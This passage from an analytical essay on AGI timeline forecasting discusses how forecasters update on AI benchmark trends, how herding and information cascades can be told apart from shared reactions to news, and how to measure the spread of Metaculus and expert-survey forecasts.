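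| Estimate | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kalman filter | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The filter tracked the survey closely, including its dips in 1997 and 2002. With the same λ, it also matched the Council's estimates in the late 1970s reasonably well. This shows that economists behaved as if they were learning sensibly, but it doesn't prove that they learned at the best possible speed. Estimates of λ are very imprecise, and the 90% interval for one of them includes zero. Edge and colleagues think the estimates are probably too high, because they don't account for errors in newly published data. If so, the economists may have adjusted slightly too fast.

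Those data errors explain much of the delay in the 1990s. In early 1997 the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%. By early 2000 statisticians had raised it to 2.7%, so economists who seem to have missed the acceleration were using figures that didn't show it. When Edge and colleagues ran the filter on revised data, the filter's estimate rose steadily in the late 1990s and no longer matched what forecasters had said. Some corrections take far longer. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) show that revisions made in 2021 greatly changed productivity estimates for 1999 and 2000.

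The ECI also changes between editions. In the edition with data to December 2025, the best score rose by 11.7 points during 2025, almost exactly halfway between the slow and fast trends. In the September 2026 edition, it rose by 12.4 points, partly because that edition includes a stronger version of one of the December models. The forecaster in the example would have ended 2025 at 62% using the later figures and 53% using the earlier ones.

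Even so, AI forecasters have less reason to revise slowly than productivity forecasters did. The noise in a year's productivity growth is about as large as the shifts economists were trying to detect. The two ECI trends differ by 7 points a year, while the noise in a year's ECI growth is about 2.6 points. If uncertainty about the trend can justify five years of slow revisions to productivity forecasts, it can justify perhaps one or two years of them in ECI forecasts.

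### When forecasters don't know how the world works

The Kalman filter assumes that forecasters know how often trends shift, but in practice they have to learn this too. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) asked whether this learning could explain why professional forecasts fail tests of rationality for decades. In simple models, Bayesian learning is too fast to explain errors that last so long.

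Their model splits the three-month Treasury bill rate into a permanent part and a temporary part. Simulated Bayesian forecasters don't know how much of each change is permanent or how quickly the temporary part fades. They start in 1951 expecting most changes to be temporary, which fits the long history of stable rates under the gold standard. They then update their beliefs on actual interest rates and make forecasts as they go. Rates rose for about three decades after 1951 and then fell for almost four.

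The simulated forecasts fail the tests in much the same way as the survey forecasts. At a horizon of three quarters, the error-on-revision slope is 0.89 for the simulated forecasts and 0.62 for the real ones, so both show underreaction. At four quarters, the simulated forecasts are too high by 0.51 percentage points on average and the real ones by 0.70. Rational learning can therefore produce errors like those that Bordalo and colleagues attributed to partial adjustment.

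Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors, which makes the match less impressive. But those beliefs are broad and fit the history before 1951. Forecasters with much vaguer starting beliefs would have made errors of almost the same average size.

In a further simulation, Farmer and colleagues chose the true process themselves. Forecasters who began by expecting too little persistence underreacted, and those who expected too much overreacted. Only forecasters whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth passed the tests. The others were still far from the truth after 70 years of data. Learning is much faster when a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do, but AI forecasters have seen few changes of trend.

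The economist Anna Cieslak, quoted by Farmer and colleagues in a presentation of their work, says such errors are hard to correct in real time because the relationships an analyst uses in hindsight would have been much harder to find then. But if rational learning can produce either underreaction or overreaction, depending on forecasters' starting beliefs, it is a useful explanation only when there is independent evidence of what those beliefs were.

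### Todd's halfway forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He now thinks that several of his figures for progress by the end of 2026 were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue, so his forecasts were "often halfway between the two" trends. On the ECI, halfway is 11.5 points a year.

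Todd wrote this account after he knew the outcome, and he doesn't say what odds he had given the faster trend. He also mentions two other errors, one of which was giving too little weight to further acceleration. The forecaster in the example gives it no weight, so she can never predict more than 15 points a year. If she had given a 10% chance to growth of 22 points a year, and lowered the chances of her other two possibilities by five percentage points each, her first forecast would have been about one point higher.

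Todd's other error was not fully appreciating that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected this in March 2025 without waiting for another model's results. His forecasts were too low partly because he was uncertain about the trend and partly because he misread the data.

Todd says he had corrected both the halfway forecasts and the misreading by the end of 2025. That was faster than the ECI alone justified at the time. He had other evidence, but a correction within about nine months doesn't suggest he was very slow to change his mind.

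### Telling learning from conservatism

One test for underreaction is whether the weight on news changes as evidence accumulates. In the two-trend example, an extra point of measured growth raises the forecast by about 0.5 points when the forecaster is at even odds, but by only 0.1 when she is 95% sure. A forecaster who always closes the same fraction of a gap doesn't show this change. But a constant weight doesn't prove underreaction, because the Kalman filter also gives news a constant weight. The test can also miss underreaction, since participants in the bookbag experiments could become less responsive as they grew surer while still giving each chip too little weight.

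Another test is to compare forecasts with outcomes across many unrelated trends that have recently changed pace. If a forecaster correctly gives each change a 50% chance of lasting, about half will last and her errors should cancel. If she gives each change only a 25% chance when half will last, her forecasts will on average be too close to the old trends. With old and new trends as far apart as those in the ECI example, her average error would be 1.75 points a year.

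This test is inconclusive for economic forecasts. Consensus forecasts underreacted in most of the series that Bordalo and colleagues studied. If the series were independent, forecasters learning with well-chosen odds would underreact in fewer of them. But the series are not independent, because nine of the 22 are interest rates or bond yields, which fell together for decades. Farmer and colleagues found underreaction in forecasts of Treasury bill rates but overreaction in the CBO's forecasts of GDP growth four and five years ahead. AI benchmarks are not independent either, because reasoning models raised scores on many of them at about the same time.

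Comparing responses to speed-ups and slowdowns also helps. A forecaster attached to the old, slow trend will resist evidence of a speed-up but readily accept evidence that it has ended. One value of λ fits the productivity forecasters' response to both the slowdown and the speed-up, so they show no such asymmetry. But someone who underreacts to all news wouldn't show it either. AI forecasters are harder to test because growth in the best ECI score has sped up once since 2023 and has had no comparable slowdown.

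The most direct method is to ask forecasters for the probability that a trend will last, and to ask again after each new result. Without those answers, a short history fits several explanations. For example, a Bayesian who gave the fast trend a one-in-three chance at the start of 2025 and updated on the readings in the table would have reached 68% by mid-2026. A conservative forecaster who started at even odds and gave each reading half its proper weight would have reached 67%.

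Besides the starting odds, an analyst must know how noisy the readings really are. Otherwise, the analyst can't distinguish a forecaster who gives each reading half its proper weight from a Bayesian who thinks the noise has twice the variance, because the two make exactly the same forecasts. Epoch's trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models. If these scatter randomly around the trend, the 90% interval for the variance of the noise runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 times the estimate, so even in September 2026 an analyst could not use these data to rule out a variance twice the estimate.

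## Herding: copying other forecasters or reacting to the same news

AGI forecasters learn from one another as well as from events in AI, so some changes in their forecasts may reflect herding. Economists have studied herding among investors and financial analysts for decades, and their main difficulty has been telling it apart from reactions to the same news.

### Why people follow a crowd or avoid it

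In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In their models, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

Suppose people announce in turn whether they think AGI will arrive by 2040. Each has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start.

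1. The first person says what her evidence suggests.
2. The second person gives the same answer if his evidence agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have said yes, the third person says yes even if her own evidence says no. The first yes cancels out her evidence, and the second tips the balance, since it probably wasn't the result of a coin toss.
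4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said yes whatever her evidence. He is therefore in the position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

Economists call it an information cascade when people copy earlier answers instead of using their own evidence. If the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, but a cascade soon forms. About a quarter of the time, everyone in the cascade repeats the wrong answer, whereas 100 people who pooled their evidence would almost certainly get it right. Because a cascade rests on the evidence of two people at most, one strong piece of public evidence can end it.

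Cascades are less likely when people give precise forecasts. A forecaster who moves from 2040 to 2041 reveals something about her evidence, whereas a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Da and Huang (2015) point out in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* that cascades are rare in forecasts of company earnings, which can take any value. AGI dates and probabilities are similar. A cascade is therefore more plausible in conversations about whether timelines are "short" or "long" than in a series of numerical forecasts.

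David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) proposed another reason to follow others: to protect one's reputation. In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which. Able managers see real evidence about an investment, so they tend to agree. The rest see only noise and agree by chance. When two managers disagree, observers suspect that at least one isn't able. The second manager to decide may therefore copy the first, even against his own evidence. If both are wrong, observers may conclude that they were able but unlucky.

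This incentive could be strong in AGI forecasting. Observers usually learn which forecasters are skilled by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but an AGI forecast may take decades to resolve. Until then, they may judge a forecaster partly by whether respected people agree with her.

Other incentives reward forecasters for differing from the consensus. Suppose a prize goes only to the person who names the closest date for AGI, most people say about 2040, and one forecaster's honest estimate is 2042. Saying 2046 instead would make her less likely to be close, but more likely to win if she is, because she would have fewer rivals nearby. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) analysed such contests. They found, in Bordalo and colleagues' summary, that forecasters competing for a single prize give too much weight to their private information, which economists call anti-herding.

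Some forecasting sites deliberately encourage anti-herding. Estimize, the earnings-forecast site that Da and Huang studied, awards points on an exponential scale so that users will reveal more of what they know. Whether forecasters herd or anti-herd therefore depends partly on their incentives, and an analyst can't assume either.

### Learning from other people's forecasts

Giving a lot of weight to the crowd is not necessarily herding. Da and Huang describe people who forecast in sequence with this equation:

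f_n = (1 − w_n) × y_n + w_n × c_{n−1}

Here f_n is the nth person's forecast, y_n is what her own evidence suggests, c_{n−1} is the consensus of the earlier forecasts, and w_n is the weight she gives that consensus. If everyone's evidence is independent and equally good, and she can work out what the earlier evidence was, she should give her own evidence a weight of 1/n. The hundredth forecaster, for example, should give the consensus a weight of 99%.

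The average of 99 other forecasts deserves much less weight if they all rely on the same sources. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, their average is only about as accurate as the average of 1.1 independent forecasts. A forecaster who knows something the others don't should give that information far more than 1% of the weight.

Even forecasters who learn correctly from one another can make the consensus worse. In the table, three people forecast in turn, and each correctly averages her own evidence with that of the people before her.

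| Forecaster | Date her own evidence suggests | Date she forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2040 | 2040 |
| Second | 2050 | 2045 |
| Third | 2060 | 2050 |
| Average | 2050 | 2045 |

The third forecast, 2050, is the best anyone can make from the three pieces of evidence. But the average forecast is 2045, because the first person's evidence influences all three forecasts and the third person's influences only one. Da and Huang prove a similar result for people who always give the consensus the same weight. Each forecast is more accurate than its author's evidence alone, but the average forecast is less accurate than the average of the evidence.

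The third forecaster would be herding if she counted the first person's evidence twice by treating 2040 and 2045 as independent estimates and averaging them with her own 2060 to get about 2048. If forecasters keep making this mistake, they can remain wrong however many of them there are, because each new forecast repeats the errors in the earliest ones.

Two laboratory experiments seem to conflict on whether seeing other people's estimates helps people. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into 12 sessions of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for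 the other two. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

When the students could see other answers, their answers converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The averages they saw were often poor guides. On the murder question, the correct answer was 198, but the first answers averaged 838 because a few students guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which is less affected by very high guesses. For this question it was 174. Metaculus displays a median, which also limits the effect of extreme answers, so its users get a better summary than some of these students did.

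Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) found a clearer benefit from discussion in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Their participants answered 16 questions alone, then discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10 and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question. Discussion also brought answers closer together on more than 80% of the questions. The results were similar whether participants earned money for their own accuracy or for their group's.

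The discussions may have helped because people exchanged reasons as well as numbers. But the experiments also measured different things. Gürçay and colleagues measured the accuracy of individuals, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the group's combined answer. The two are related by an identity:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Errors here are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance between individual answers and the group's mean. In the Zurich experiment, diversity fell a lot while collective error hardly changed, so average individual error must have fallen. Both experiments therefore fit Da and Huang's model, in which people improve their own forecasts by looking at the crowd's without improving the crowd's forecast. A Metaculus user who moves towards the median may be doing the same.

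### How shared news moves forecasters together

Suppose each forecaster's revision has two parts:

r_i = s + e_i

Here s is the effect of news that everyone sees, and e_i is the effect of news that only forecaster i sees. Suppose s and e_i are independent, with standard deviations of 3 years and 1 year. Each forecaster's revision then has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Two forecasters share only s, so their revisions have a covariance of 9 and a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9, even though neither has seen the other's forecast.

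In a large crowd of such people, at least 80% would revise in the same direction in 78% of periods. Forecasters of the American economy agree much less often. In the 22 series that Bordalo and colleagues studied, at least 80% of forecasters revised the same way in an average of about 27% of quarters, ranging from 10% (state and local government consumption) to 46% (one of the two series on ten-year Treasury yields). If the two-part model describes these forecasters, their revisions have correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6.

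Bordalo and colleagues conclude that economic forecasters see different news, pay attention to different parts of it, or use different models. Some forecasters also leave their forecasts unchanged, which makes 80% agreement harder to reach. In an average quarter, 23% of those forecasting the main American short-term interest rate made no change.

If 80% or more of AGI forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction in most years, they would agree more often than these economists, but that would not be evidence of copying. Forecasters should agree more on yearly revisions than on quarterly ones, because shared news accumulates over a year while temporary changes of mind tend to cancel out. Much AI news is also public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, people could have tried it separately and all reached the same conclusion.

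Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma call this spurious herding. In their standard example, interest rates rise and many investors sell shares at once. Each investor is reacting to the rate rise, so none needs to know what the others are doing.

### Why the group average cannot show who is copying

The economist Charles Manski (1993) described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. He compared it to watching a person and her mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell which was moving the other.

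We can see the same problem in a simple model of copying. Suppose each forecaster reports a mixture of her own view, p_i, and the group's average forecast, m:

f_i = (1 − h)p_i + hm

The number h measures how much she copies. If we average both sides over the whole group, the average of f_i is m, so

m = (1 − h)p̄ + hm

where p̄ is the average of the private views. This simplifies to m = p̄ for any h below 1. The consensus is therefore the same whether people copy a little or a lot, and only the spread of their forecasts changes. If people copy last month's consensus instead of the current one, the average lags, as it does under slow updating.

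If everyone forecasts in every period, regressing each forecaster's revisions on the group's average revision gives slopes that average exactly 1, because the group's revision is the average of the individual ones. This is true whether or not forecasters copy one another, so the average slope can't be used to detect herding.

### Looking for moves towards the crowd

An analyst can tell copying from a shared reaction to news only if forecasters differed in what they knew about each other's forecasts, and that difference was unrelated to what they knew about the world.

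One way to look for herding is to check whether forecasters who are far from the consensus later move towards it. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt did this with exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. When they compared each person's forecast with the consensus from the same month, 86% of their regressions suggested herding. But forecasters may not have seen that consensus when they made their forecasts. With an older consensus, which forecasters could have seen, the figure fell to 44%.

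Even that result may not reflect copying. Suppose a forecaster who would normally predict AGI in 2045 says 2060 one month because she is in a gloomy mood. If the consensus is also 2045, her next forecast will probably be closer to it, whether or not she has looked at it. Any random error in a forecast creates this pattern, because an unusual forecast tends to be followed by a more typical one.

The test is more convincing if it covers a period without relevant news and compares people who saw the consensus with people who didn't. Such periods are hard to find for AGI forecasts, because some major laboratory releases a model every few weeks and forecasters can take months to absorb an old result.

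Another approach is to look at who moves first. If an influential forecaster publishes an earlier date and others follow within days, they may have copied her, or she may read the news faster. Da and Huang had a way to tell the difference because they could use share prices as a separate measure of the news about each company. They identified influential Estimize users by how often they forecast, how accurate they were, how many people viewed their forecasts, and whether later forecasts tended to follow theirs.

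When an influential user forecast higher earnings than the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise. If the company's share price had been falling, the final consensus also became less accurate, which suggests that others had copied a mistaken forecast. When influential users forecast lower earnings while the price was falling, they made the final consensus more accurate. AGI forecasters have no equivalent of the share price, but an analyst could check whether an influential forecaster changed their forecast before or after a jump in benchmark scores.

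### Hiding the crowd's forecast

The most direct way to distinguish copying from reacting to the same news is to hide other people's forecasts from some forecasters at random. Da and Huang first used existing records of which Estimize users had viewed other forecasts before making their own. Across 1,317 earnings announcements, users who had looked gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate when more of its contributors had looked.

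People who know little about a company may be more likely to look, so these records can't prove that looking caused the difference. So in the second and third quarters of 2015, Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide the page from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the page. The consensus of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate.

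In the pilot experiment, users made a blind forecast and could then immediately see the page and revise their forecast. The same person forecast the same company twice within a short time, so the news was almost constant. The consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the revised ones for 10 of the 13 companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. In November 2015, Estimize began to hide the consensus from all users until they had made a forecast.

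Thirteen companies is a small sample. Earnings forecasts also resolve within months, so people can learn how far to trust one another. But a forecasting site could run the same experiment on AGI dates. Without waiting for AGI, it could measure how far people move their forecasts when the median appears, though it would need outcomes to judge whether they moved too far.

### The Bernhardt statistic

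When outcomes are available, analysts can look for herding in the forecast errors. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test for the earnings forecasts of financial analysts. It uses this statistic:

S = ½ × [P(F > X | F > C) + P(F < X | F < C)]

F is a person's forecast, C is the consensus when she published it, and X is the outcome. The first probability is how often a forecast above the consensus is also above the outcome. The second is how often a forecast below the consensus is also below the outcome.

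Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2045, while the consensus is 2035. If her beliefs are well calibrated and she reports 2045, AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after her forecast. If she herds and reports 2040, her forecast is still later than the consensus, but the chance that AGI arrives before it is less than half, perhaps 40%. Likewise, if a forecaster whose median is earlier than the consensus shifts her forecast towards it, the chance that AGI arrives after her forecast is less than half. S is therefore below 0.5 for forecasters who herd, 0.5 for those who report their true medians, and above 0.5 for those who exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

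Averaging the two probabilities protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. If a recession makes most earnings worse than expected, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 80% of the time, while those below it might be too low only 20% of the time, but the average is still 50%. Bernhardt and colleagues say their test also allows for analysts who share information or who are all too optimistic.

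They found that analysts anti-herd. An analyst whose news is better than the consensus forecasts higher than the news warrants, and one whose news is worse forecasts too low. Allayioti and Garratt found a similar pattern in exchange-rate forecasts, where S was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters. But noise can also raise S, because a forecast that is too high by chance will probably be above both the consensus and the outcome, even if the forecaster wasn't trying to stand out. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied views and random error.

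Studies that use other methods do find herding among analysts. *Do financial analysts herd?* uses a theoretical result that adding forecasters reduces the spread of forecasts if they want to be near one another and increases it if they want to stand apart. It finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* examines stock recommendations. Share prices respond more strongly when an analyst revises a recommendation away from the consensus than toward it, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd. Recommendations come in a few broad categories, so they leave out much of the evidence behind them, like the yes-or-no answers in a cascade. This may be one reason analysts appear to herd in their recommendations but not in the earnings forecasts that Bernhardt and colleagues studied.

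Nobody can calculate S for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, and that single event would not be enough to test for herding. Suppose the consensus is 2035 and AGI arrives in 2038. Every forecast earlier than 2035 is also earlier than the outcome, so the second probability is 1 and S cannot be below 0.5, however much forecasters copied each other. If AGI arrives before 2035, the first probability is 1 and S again cannot be below 0.5. The test needs many separate events. To distinguish an S of 0.45 from 0.5 at the usual 5% level, an analyst would need nearly 400 independent forecasts.

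### What AGI forecasters see of one another

AGI forecasters can easily copy each other. Metaculus' community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, according to the site's *FAQ*. Users can normally see it before they make their own forecasts. The site can hide it for a while after a question opens, but the main AGI questions have been open for years. A user who always copied the community prediction would also score well for accuracy, since the median is usually a good forecast.

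The extra weight on recent forecasts lets the median respond to news even if many users never return to update. If later users have learned correctly from earlier ones, their forecasts contain more information and deserve the extra weight. But if recent users have mostly copied the median they saw, the new median will largely repeat the old one.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence about how much AGI forecasters influence one another. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that they spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

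The two groups still disagreed about AI at the end, and they disagreed more about it than about any other subject in the tournament. Both groups predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Both groups also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. The superforecasters gave it 20.5% and the experts 45.5%.

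Four months of contact, with rewards for persuading people, did not bring the two groups to a consensus. If AGI forecasters readily adopted the views of whoever they were talking to, the groups should have ended much closer together. The final figures can't show how far persuasion moved either group, because the gap may have been wider at the start. People may also be more willing to copy those they already agree with, and agreement between the groups is a poor test of that.

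The teams' written explanations give more direct evidence that forecasters used other people's forecasts. One team argued that, without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the subject, and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the Metaculus community. On another question, the same team noted that Cotra had recently moved her dates earlier and that Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier, to 2042, within months. It also cited estimates by Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

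Deferring to all three forecasts as if they were independent could mean counting some evidence twice, which is the mistake the third forecaster made in the earlier example. Karnofsky based his estimates partly on Cotra's model of how much computing power advanced AI would need, and Metaculus users may have read her work too. The team doesn't say in its explanation how much weight it gave these forecasts, so we can't conclude from the explanation that the team herded.

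The team also listed the new language and image models that it thought had moved the Metaculus date. Its members could try some of those models themselves, and someone who did might have forecast 2042 without visiting Metaculus.

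## Spread among forecasters as a sign of herding

Copying can't be seen in a group's average, but it should narrow the spread of individual forecasts. A forecaster who gives the average a weight of h ends up at 1 − h times her original distance from it. If everyone gives it a weight of one half, the spread halves at once, even without news.

Shared news rarely narrows the spread so quickly. News that moves every forecast by the same number of years doesn't narrow it at all. Strong evidence does, because forecasters rely less on the different views they started with. If their beliefs follow bell curves, Bayes's theorem gives

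new estimate = k × old estimate + (1 − k) × x

k = n / (v + n)

Here x is the date the evidence points to, n is the variance of the noise in the evidence, and v is the variance of the forecaster's own beliefs. If v is the same for everyone, the spread shrinks to k times its old size. The spread halves only if n equals v, which means the new evidence must be as informative as everything each forecaster knew before.

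News that strong would also make each forecaster more certain, shrinking the standard deviation of her own beliefs to √k times its old size. Copying need not make her more certain. In the table, the standard deviation of the central estimates starts at 10 years.

| | Spread of central estimates | Each forecaster's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 years | 20 years |
| After strong shared evidence (k = 0.5) | 5 years | 14 years |
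| After everyone moves halfway to the average | 5 years | 20 years |

Convergence is therefore better evidence of copying when forecasters remain as uncertain as before. If they become more certain, copying is still possible, because people may gain confidence when others agree with them.

### Measuring the spread

Dispersion is usually measured by the standard deviation or interquartile range of forecasters' median dates. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of those dates. It is safer for AGI forecasts because a few people give extremely distant dates, which can greatly inflate the standard deviation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines individual answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 50% chance that machines could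 do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310.

Both measures can falsely indicate herding when forecasters come to expect the event sooner. Suppose that in 2020 three forecasters expect AGI in 20, 40 and 80 years, and some news then halves everyone's estimate of the time remaining. Their dates move from 2040, 2060 and 2100 to 2030, 2040 and 2060. The gap between the earliest and latest dates falls from 60 years to 30, although nobody has copied anyone. The shift toward earlier AGI dates after 2020 would have narrowed the spread in the same way.

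Analysts can allow for this by measuring the spread in the logarithm of the time remaining. In the example, the forecaster with the latest date expects to wait four times as long as the one with the earliest, both before and after the news, so the gap in natural logarithms stays at 1.39.

But the gap in logarithms can grow even when no one changes her forecast. If the three forecasters keep their new dates until 2025, they will have 5, 15 and 35 years left. The longest wait will then be seven times the shortest, and the gap in logarithms will have grown to 1.95. A fall in dispersion is therefore more convincing if it appears in both calendar years and logarithms.

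### What the quartiles on Metaculus measure

Metaculus displays quartiles beside its median AGI date, and it is tempting to treat the distance between them as dispersion. But each user submits a whole probability distribution, and the site combines these distributions into one. Its quartiles can be far apart because users disagree or because they all think the date is very uncertain. For an average of many distributions, the two parts add up:

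total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between forecasters' means

If every Metaculus user gave the same distribution, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2038, the site would display those two years. It would display the same years if each user were certain of a single date, with a quarter of the dates before 2027 and a quarter after 2038. Forecasts differ between users only in the second case, where that dispersion accounts for the whole width of the displayed range.

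Copying would therefore have only a small effect on the displayed quartiles. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI to uncertainty within forecasts and 51% to disagreement between forecasters, across all the questions that allowed this split. If the split is similar on Metaculus, copying that halved the spread of users' central estimates would reduce the standard deviation of the combined distribution by only 21%.

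The table uses archived copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the question with four conditions for AGI.

| Date of copy | Lower and upper quartiles | Distance between quartiles | Time to median | Distance ÷ time to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026, April 2038 | 11.5 years | 5.1 years | 2.3 |
| August 2025 | November 2027, December 2041 | 14.0 years | 6.9 years | 2.0 |
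| October 2025 | October 2028, June 2045 | 16.7 years | 7.6 years | 2.2 |
| Between May and October 2026 | March 2028, October 2036 | 8.6 years | 4.1 to 4.5 years | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The gap between the quartiles, in years, widened during 2025 and then shrank by almost half. The gap stayed at about twice the time to the median, so most of the change came from the median date moving later and then earlier again, rather than from forecasters disagreeing more and then suddenly agreeing.

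The spread narrowed slightly on the logarithmic measure. The time to the upper quartile was about 8 times the time to the lower quartile in February 2025 and 6.7 times in October, a fall of about 9% in logarithms. This is too small to support a claim of herding, especially since it could come from either part of the variance.

A wrong date on an archived copy would make these calculations wrong. The number of people who have forecast on a question normally only rises, so it can be used to check the dates. The count was 1,499 in the February copy, 1,741 in August and about 1,800 by the end of October. Another Metaculus copy, with a median of November 2031, has a storage date in autumn 2025 but shows only 1,421 forecasters, so it must be older than the February copy. Using its storage date would put the median for autumn 2025 about a year and a half too early.

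The same thing happened with an easier companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its forecaster count fell from 1,554 in one stored copy of the Metaculus page to 1,523 in a copy stored two months later, in February 2025. The forecaster count in the table's latest row is too rounded to help date it, but Metaculus lists a resolved question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026 beside the AGI question, so the row's figures must come from after that date.

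The spread of forecasts on the companion question also shows no sign of narrowing. The gap between the quartiles was 2.1 times the time left until the median date in December 2024, and about 2.4 times in July 2025, when the Metaculus median was May 2027.

### Individual answers in surveys and panels

Surveys that keep each person's answer allow spread to be measured directly. AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Among those asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, 15% said 7 years or less and 15% said 50 years or more. For a second question, about every occupation, the figures were 20 and 200 years. The gap between the two figures is about four times as large for occupations as for tasks, but only 17% larger on a logarithmic scale.

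The wording of the questions accounts for some of this variety. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should become able to do every task and every occupation at about the same time. Yet the survey's published median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents also gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of dates. The half of the sample asked for dates gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of machines doing every task. The half asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Adamczewski notes that one could therefore call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

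He also warns against reading the survey's 95% confidence band as a range of opinion. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average curve, so it narrows as the sample grows. AI Impacts had 738 respondents in 2022, and the larger sample in 2023 would have roughly halved the band's width if researchers disagreed as much as before. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

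AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and it has released anonymised answers from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But each survey drew its own sample, so the spread can change because the mix of respondents changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found large differences between the forecasts of Asian and North American researchers. Suppose one group says 2045, another says 2085, and each makes up half the sample. The standard deviation is 20 years. If the first group makes up 80% of the next sample, the standard deviation falls to 16 years, even though neither group has changed its answer.

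A fixed panel avoids this problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such repeated questioning may help separate real updating from noise.

The panel's first results show a gap between dispersion and the width of a combined distribution. When experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the middle half of their central estimates ran from 9% to 30%. The quartiles of the combined distribution were about 30% further apart, at 7.3% and 34.6%. Experts disagreed even more about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave it less than a 30% chance,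 and another quarter gave it more than 81%.

The ranges in published summaries of AGI forecasts usually describe the typical forecaster's uncertainty rather than how much forecasters disagree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046, with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2097. Hadshar explains that these intervals summarise the early and late dates that individuals gave. The 14-year gap between the groups was therefore small compared with the typical person's uncertainty, but the intervals don't show how far members of either group disagreed with one another.

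### Whether the groups converged

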